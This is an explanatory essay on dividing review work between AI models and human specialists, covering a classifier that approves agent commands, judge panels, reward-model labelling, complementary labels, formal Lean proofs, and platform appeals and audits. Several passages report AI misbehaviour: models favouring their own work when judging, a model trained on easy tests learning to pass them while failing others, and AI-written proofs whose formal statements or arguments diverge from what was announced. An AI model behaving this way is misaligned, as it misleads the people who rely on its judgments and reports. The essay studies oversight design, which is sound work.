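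The routing rule shows why asking people to approve every command is a bad use of their time. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and users catch 13.6% of those. They would answer about 7,400 requests for each dangerous command they stop, which would take about ten hours at five seconds per request. A person who saw only the few most doubtful commands would probably catch a larger share, because they would have less time to get used to clicking "approve".

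In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default reviewer for several kinds of subscription. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This fits the rule because errors there do serious damage, but it works only if those people read the request.

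### Errors that several judges share

Anthropic's experiment also shows that a second judge may add little. The classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some commands were evidently harder for both to recognise. But routing depends on people doing relatively well on the cases the model gets wrong. In the Google DeepMind study, people were less accurate on the sentences the model was unsure about, but their accuracy fell much less than the model's.

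Even a specialist can lose much of their advantage on hard cases. In the first example, the specialist was wrong 10% of the time overall and the model 30%. Suppose that on the cases the model is unsure about, the specialist is wrong 35% of the time and the model 45%. The specialist then prevents only 10 errors per 100 cases, so at 25 per judgment, using the specialist is worthwhile only if an error costs more than 250. A developer who used the overall error rates would set that threshold at 125 and, if an error cost between 125 and 250, would pay for specialist judgments that weren't worth it.

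Asking several models doesn't necessarily help either. According to *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026), a model with a different name or prompt may be so similar to the judges already on the panel that its verdict adds little to theirs. If three models have learned the same false claim about a drug from the same web pages, a fourth will probably repeat it.

This limits how useful disagreement between models is as a reason to call an expert. If two models disagree about a yes-or-no question, at least one of them must be wrong, so the case is worth checking. But if they make the same mistake, they will agree, and the expert will never see the case. The obvious safeguard is again to have the expert check a random sample of the cases on which the models agree.

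### Models that favour their own work

A model's error rate can also depend on who produced the item it judges. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work.

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* describes a controlled experiment on résumé screening, a common form of triage. Language models consistently chose résumés they had written over those written by people or other models, even when content quality was controlled for. An employer that screens applicants with such a model may therefore favour people who used the same model to write their résumés.

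A model may often choose its own answer because that answer is the best one, so a fairer test of bias uses only wrong answers. If a model picks its own wrong answers more often than equally plausible wrong answers from other models, it is favouring its own work.

Self-preference can make a model's average error rate misleading. Suppose a model is wrong about 20% of work by people and other models but 50% of its own, and its own work makes up a third of the cases. Its overall error rate is 30%, as in the first example. If an error costs 100 and the specialist's total cost is 35 per case, every case would go to the model based on the average, because its average cost is 30. With separate error rates, the model should judge the work of others, at an average cost of 20, and the specialist should judge the model's own work, for which the model's average cost is 50.

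A different model may be a cheaper alternative to a specialist, as long as it doesn't share the first model's preferences.

### Routing the labels used in training

Developers can apply the same ideas to the preference labels used in RLHF. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) describes a system in which an ordinary reward model judges most pairs of answers, and a stronger, more expensive language model judges the pairs where the reward model is most uncertain. The stronger model's verdicts are then used directly in training.

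The pairs a reward model scores with the least certainty aren't always the most important to get right. The model may be uncertain because it can't evaluate the answers well or because they are about equally good. If the answers are nearly equal, choosing the wrong one does little harm, so paying for a better judge gains little. A confident preference for a fluent wrong answer does more damage, but a system that sends only uncertain pairs for review would miss it.

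*AURA* (2026) is designed for a limited human review budget. A language model first labels the better answer in each pair. People check some of these labels, and the system uses their verdicts to estimate how likely the model is to agree with people on the unchecked pairs. It then corrects the labels and picks more pairs for review.

This should help when people are better judges than the model, for instance of whether a joke is funny. But AURA counts a model's choice as an error whenever it differs from the human choice. If hurried raters mostly prefer fluent wrong answers, as in the earlier example, the system will tend to learn to treat the model's correct choices as errors. For such questions, the budget would be better spent on a few careful judgments than on many hurried ones.

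Besides settling individual cases, experts can help improve the written instructions for labelling, called the codebook. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses disagreement between models to find difficult cases, then uses experts' feedback on those cases to help language models revise the codebook. With a small amount of this feedback, the models produced a better codebook than the one experts had written by hand.

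An explanation can justify the specialist's cost by preventing errors in many later cases. In the first example, the specialist costs 25 and lowers the chance of an error by 20 percentage points. If an error costs only 10, asking about one case saves 2, which is less than the specialist's cost. If the answer improves the instructions enough to bring the same reduction in 13 similar cases, it saves 26, which is more than that cost. A specialist's time may therefore be better spent on a common misunderstanding than on a harder but rare case.

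The expert's corrections can become training data too. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model write video captions of 200 to 400 words. Trained experts looked for mistakes, such as confusing a zoom with a camera moving forward, and explained how to fix them. The model then revised the caption. Each correction produced a preference label, which marked the revised caption as better than the original, and an explanation of what had been wrong. How much models learned depended heavily on whether the experts' critiques were accurate, complete and specific about how to fix the caption.

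## What can be done when nobody available can judge the whole case?

Routing only works if somebody on the list can judge the whole case. But a patient's symptoms may involve several branches of medicine, and an AI model may write a proof that no mathematician has yet understood. People may still be able to rule out one answer, check one part, or confirm that a computer has checked the right thing. If they can't, an organisation can make its quick decisions easier to reverse.

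### Asking specialists what they can rule out

A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem isn't the heart. A judgment like this is called a complementary label, because it identifies a wrong option without saying which one is right. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use such labels to estimate a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions that no single specialist could answer. Each option has to belong to a different field:

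1. For each question, the researchers pick one of the *K* options at random and go to the specialist in that field.
2. The specialist says whether the answer lies in their field.
3. A "yes" gives the right answer, which is an ordinary label. A "no" rules out one option, which is a complementary label.
4. On the questions with a "no", the researchers count how often the model avoided the ruled-out option.

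That share, *q*, is higher than the model's accuracy *A*, because a wrong answer often avoids the ruled-out option too. With four options, it does so two times in three. In general,

*q* = *A* + (1 − *A*)(*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1),

and solving for *A* gives

*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

If *K* is 4 and the model avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. The choice in the first step has to be random because specialists who chose what to rule out might pick the most obviously wrong options. The model would avoid those too, and the estimate would be too high.

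Complementary labels contain less information than ordinary ones. To match the precision of *n* ordinary labels, researchers need

(1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*) × *n*

complementary labels. With four options and 70% accuracy, that is about 3.9 times as many, so 386 complementary labels are as good as 100 ordinary ones.

The method is less wasteful than this suggests, because some specialists say "yes". With four options, about 100 of 400 questions would get a "yes", which gives an ordinary label, and the other 300 would get a "no", which gives a complementary one. Yin and colleagues combine the estimates from the two kinds of label, giving more weight to the more precise estimate. By their formulas, the 400 short answers would be about as informative as 178 ordinary labels.

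If specialists are as reliable as the method assumes, the researchers could grade a single model with fewer labels by sending each question to the specialist in the field the model chose. That specialist's "yes" or "no" would show directly whether the model was right. Random labels are more useful for comparing many models, because researchers can collect them once and reuse them.

#### Experiments with generated labels

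Yin and colleagues used questions with known answers in their experiments. Instead of asking specialists to label them, they generated the labels that perfect specialists would have given, so the experiments test the formulas but not how well people would do the labelling.

The formulas worked as expected. On medical exam questions, 300 complementary labels gave an average estimate of 92.7%, the same as the model's accuracy on the full set. In two tasks closer to the intended use, the model sorted medical abstracts by type of disease and Japanese companies' financial reports into 16 industries. The table shows the estimated accuracy, with the typical standard deviation in brackets.

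| Task | Ordinary labels | Complementary labels (*K* − 1 times as many) | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | 70.4% (1.0) | 68.8% (1.1) | 69.7% (0.7) |
| Financial reports, small set | 19.4% (7.1) | 10.8% (16.5) | 18.0% (6.5) |
| Financial reports, larger set | 21.7% (2.9) | 26.6% (5.9) | 22.6% (2.6) |

Complementary labels alone were nearly useless for the small set of financial reports. With 16 options and a model accuracy of about 20%, replacing one ordinary label takes about 71 complementary ones. The method therefore works best when there are few options and the model is already fairly good.

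Yin and colleagues also used the labels to improve AI systems. They ran two programs that try different ways of combining calls to a model and keep the ones that score best. With scores based on complementary labels, the programs found systems that beat several hand-designed ones on three sets of questions. The researchers tried both *q* and the converted estimate as the score and reported the better result, which slightly overstates how well the method works. The two scores rank any set of candidates in the same order, so the difference between their results was probably mostly luck.

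#### When specialists rule out the right answer

Real specialists will sometimes rule out the right answer. Yin and colleagues leave this problem to future work, but its effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a share *e* of the complementary labels are wrong in this way, and the specialists' mistakes are unrelated to the model's. The estimated accuracy is then

*A* − *e*(*KA* − 1).

If 5% of the labels are wrong, a model that is truly 70% accurate on four-option questions scores 61%, and a perfect model scores 85%. With ten options, the 70% model scores only 40%. The most accurate models lose the most, because more of their correct answers are marked wrong.

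Researchers could estimate *e* with hidden test items and correct for it. But the correction would make the accuracy estimate worse if the specialists and the model tended to get the same questions wrong. Suppose all the wrong labels are on questions that the model also answers wrongly. Its wrong answers to those questions are then marked correct, and its estimated accuracy rises to 75%. The correction would raise it further, to about 88%.

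The method also needs questions where each possible answer falls within a specialist's field. Yin and colleagues suggest software debugging as an example, since each engineer can say whether a fault lies in their own component. The method works there unless every component is sound and the fault lies in how two of them interact.

### Splitting the task into parts

The same weakness affects task decomposition, in which different people check different parts of a task. Yin and colleagues cite a 2021 project by Jeff Wu and others in which a model summarises short passages of a book, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. A person can compare each summary with the short text it came from without having read the book.

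The final summary can be wrong even when every step looks acceptable. Suppose the murderer in a detective novel says in chapter 2 that she was in Paris, and a train ticket mentioned in chapter 30 proves she wasn't. The summary of chapter 30 leaves out the ticket because it seems trivial to anyone who has read only that chapter. Both chapter summaries are fair, but the book summary based on them presents her false alibi as true.

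A cardiologist might approve the blood thinner apixaban for a patient while a neurologist approves carbamazepine for the same patient's epilepsy. Each is a reasonable choice on its own, but carbamazepine makes the body clear apixaban faster, which can leave the patient at risk of a clot. If nobody is responsible for checking the combination, both specialists may miss this risk.

Splitting a task into more parts makes each part easier to check but creates more ways for the parts to conflict. Ten parts form 45 pairs, and 20 parts form 190. If each pair has a 0.2% chance of a conflict that neither checker can see, the chance of at least one such conflict is about 9% with ten parts and 32% with 20. In most real tasks, fewer pairs can conflict, because many of the parts are unrelated.

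Each specialist can write down what their verdict assumes, such as "the patient takes nothing that speeds up the removal of this drug". Another person can then compare the lists, which takes less knowledge than judging the whole plan. But specialists will only list the assumptions they know they are making. It is safer to have somebody check how the parts fit together, as a pharmacist does with prescriptions. This helps only if the check takes less knowledge than judging the whole case, because otherwise anyone able to do it could have judged the case without splitting it.

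### Output that a computer can check

A formal proof is a mathematical proof split into steps so small that a computer can check each one and how they fit together. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the software checks the proof down to the rules of logic and the foundations of mathematics.

Until recently, formal proof took too much work to be a general remedy. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took around 20 years of human labour. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

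OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released in October 2026, shows how useful such a check can be when nobody can judge the argument. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes the conjecture as being about problems with many constraints, for which even a poor approximate solution is extremely hard to find. In a unique game, each variable gets one of a fixed number of colours, and each constraint links two variables so that the colour of one determines the colour of the other. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to tell games in which almost all the constraints can be met at once from games in which almost none can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

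Dana Moshkovitz, the specialist who struggled to read the paper, called its central construction "alien craziness", according to Aaronson. She asked an AI model what one part of the proof was supposed to achieve, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered across the paper. But the proof came with a certificate in Lean, a proof-checking language, so mathematicians could rely on the theorem before they understood why it was true.

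#### Is it the right theorem?

Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. To prove that a problem is NP-hard, a mathematician gives a fast procedure for turning every case of a known hard problem into a case of the new one. If the formal statement left out the requirement that the procedure be fast, the theorem would be easy to prove and Lean would accept the proof, but the result would be worthless. The procedure could solve the hard problem, however long that took, and then produce a case of the new problem with the same answer.

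A mistake that makes a formal theorem false does less harm than one that makes it easier to prove than intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because the natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could get a proof of this statement past Lean, so the mistake would come to light.

Just reading the statement can be a big job. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. According to the Xena blog, the definitions behind the statement take up about 5,600 lines of AI-written code. At 30 seconds a line, someone who knows both group theory and Lean would need about 47 hours to read them. The blog's writer had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic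 groups, a set of exceptional cases.

Xena counted 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code and found that in about 38 (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. A general reviewer who saw "checked in Lean" and looked no further would have used the certificate as a proxy cue.

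In November 2026 Douglas, Gross and three other theoretical and mathematical physicists reported on another OpenAI result in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. They compared the definitions in the proof's Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and found that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and three weeks later Douglas and colleagues reported that the proof had passed them. A computer could check the proof, but it took specialists to notice that the theorem fell short of what had been announced.

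#### Does the written proof match?

A formal proof may also differ from the written proof published with it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. An AI model may change the argument while trying to produce a proof that Lean will accept.

If the formal statement is right, the theorem is proved, so a reader who only wants to know whether it is true can ignore errors in the written proof. But a mathematician who reuses a step from the written proof may be relying on something that Lean never checked.

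Bastounis and colleagues also show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, so no program can translate every possible text faithfully. An expert may still be able to check a particular paper, just as programmers can show that a particular program will finish even though no method works for all programs.

Cole (2026) reports in *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* that Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich found mismatches between papers and code in work from several sources, including OpenAI and Axiom. The group built HumanLean to produce formal proofs that people can read. Human reviewers found no mismatches in nine papers, but that result is still consistent with a mismatch rate of up to 28%. Vechev says there are too few experts to check all the AI-written proofs.

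Nobody can write a formal, checkable statement of most triage judgments, such as "this physicist deserves an article" or "this joke is offensive". Reviewers can sometimes use weaker checks, such as the quotations that Wiki Education asks authors to supply, or tests for a computer program. But a check protects a reviewer only if it covers everything that matters. When Wen and colleagues trained a model to pass easy tests, it learned to write programs that passed those tests and failed others.

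### Holding the decision open

When no check is available, an organisation can postpone its final decision. Douglas and colleagues at first withheld OpenAI's material while they reviewed it, which was controversial. They came to favour a short, fixed hold, so that a result comes out with an account of what it does and does not establish. But they thought a group shouldn't set the rules it applies, so they released the remaining material marked "unassessed" until physicists had discussed a policy.

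A label like that lets other specialists start work straight away, which makes sense for a proof that few people will act on immediately. The label would be a poor safeguard against a wrong drug dose, because many readers would ignore it.

Waiting also has a downside. In the earlier example where an error costs 200, sending a case to the specialist instead of the model saves 15 on average, so if each day's delay costs 1, waiting is worthwhile for at most 15 days. The organisation has to make somebody responsible for coming back to the case, or a provisional decision can become final by neglect, as happened with the Strickland draft.

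### What appeals reveal

Appeals rely on the people affected to reopen a case. Social media companies handle enough appeals to provide useful figures, partly because the European Union's Digital Services Act gives users a right to challenge moderation decisions. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports how often platforms reversed themselves and how often outside bodies overruled them. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers one of those bodies, and Automattic publishes figures for its platform Tumblr.

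| Who decided the appeal | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms themselves, over two years | 165 million | 30% |
| Tumblr, first half of 2025, without duplicates | 6,215 | 52% |
| Out-of-court bodies, first half of 2025 | over 1,800 | 52% of closed cases |
| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026, content reviewed | 2,907 | 59% |

Appeals Centre Europe overturned 52% of the removals it reviewed and 63% of the decisions to leave a post up, so it found many false rejections and false acceptances. The figures don't show whether the first reviewers lacked time or knowledge, because nobody varied how much of each they had. The Centre's own verdicts could also be wrong.

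These percentages are not error rates, because people who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case. Here are two invented platforms that each remove 10,000 posts and decide every appeal correctly:

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts wrongly removed | 500 | 2,000 |
| Their authors who appeal | 100 (20%) | 100 (5%) |
| Authors of rightly removed posts who appeal | 95 (1%) | 96 (1.2%) |
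| Appeals that succeed | 51% | 51% |
| Wrong removals that nobody appeals | 400 | 1,900 |

Platform B makes four times as many mistakes, but its appeals succeed at the same rate because more of its wronged users give up.

People have many reasons not to appeal. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to decide a case, by which time a post about an election or a protest may no longer matter. It accepts posts in most EU languages, but users have to fill in its forms in one of seven. Newcomers may not know that they can appeal, or may assume that the reviewer was right. Reviewers are also more likely to misjudge newcomers and speakers of less common languages, so appeals may miss the most common errors. If a developer trained a classifier only on successful appeals, most of the examples would come from confident, persistent users.

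False acceptances can be even harder to find this way. A user can report a hateful post, but someone who gets a wrong answer about a drug has no reason to complain unless they know it is wrong.

An appeal also needs a judge who knows something the first one didn't. The Burmese user's appeal within Facebook went to another reviewer who applied the same rule, and it failed. The new judge must also be able to see the case. In 72% of its decisions, Appeals Centre Europe found for the user by default, without judging who was right, because the platform had not sent the content.

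### Auditing a random sample

In a random audit, the organisation sends specialists a random sample of settled cases, including ones that nobody appealed, so the audit doesn't depend on complaints. If the specialists find 20 errors in 400 cases, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a margin of about two percentage points either way. That is easily precise enough to tell Platform A from Platform B. The specialists shouldn't see the original verdict, since reviewers in the Harvard experiment often moved their scores towards other people's.

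As with hidden test items, a good overall result can hide many errors in a small group. If 1% of posts are in Quechua, a simple random sample of 400 would contain about four of them. The organisation should draw a separate sample of perhaps 200 Quechua posts, then weight each group by its real share of posts when calculating the overall error rate.

Specialists would have to check about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one example of an error that affects one case in 1,000. If such an error could kill someone, it is better to look for it directly, for instance by checking every answer that mentions a dose.

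When no single specialist can judge a case, an audit has the same problem as the original review. It can bring several specialists together to judge the case. Doing this for every case reviewed would be too expensive, but it may be affordable for an audit of a few hundred. The specialists can also rule out options or check separate parts of a case, as long as somebody checks how the parts fit together.

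An audit estimates how many people were wronged but identifies only those in the sample. To help the others, the organisation has to work out what caused the errors and reopen similar cases. If auditors had discovered Facebook's mistake about *ta-yote*, the company could have reviewed every post removed under the same rule, including those whose authors never appealed. To do so, it would have needed copies of the deleted posts and a record of which rule each reviewer applied.
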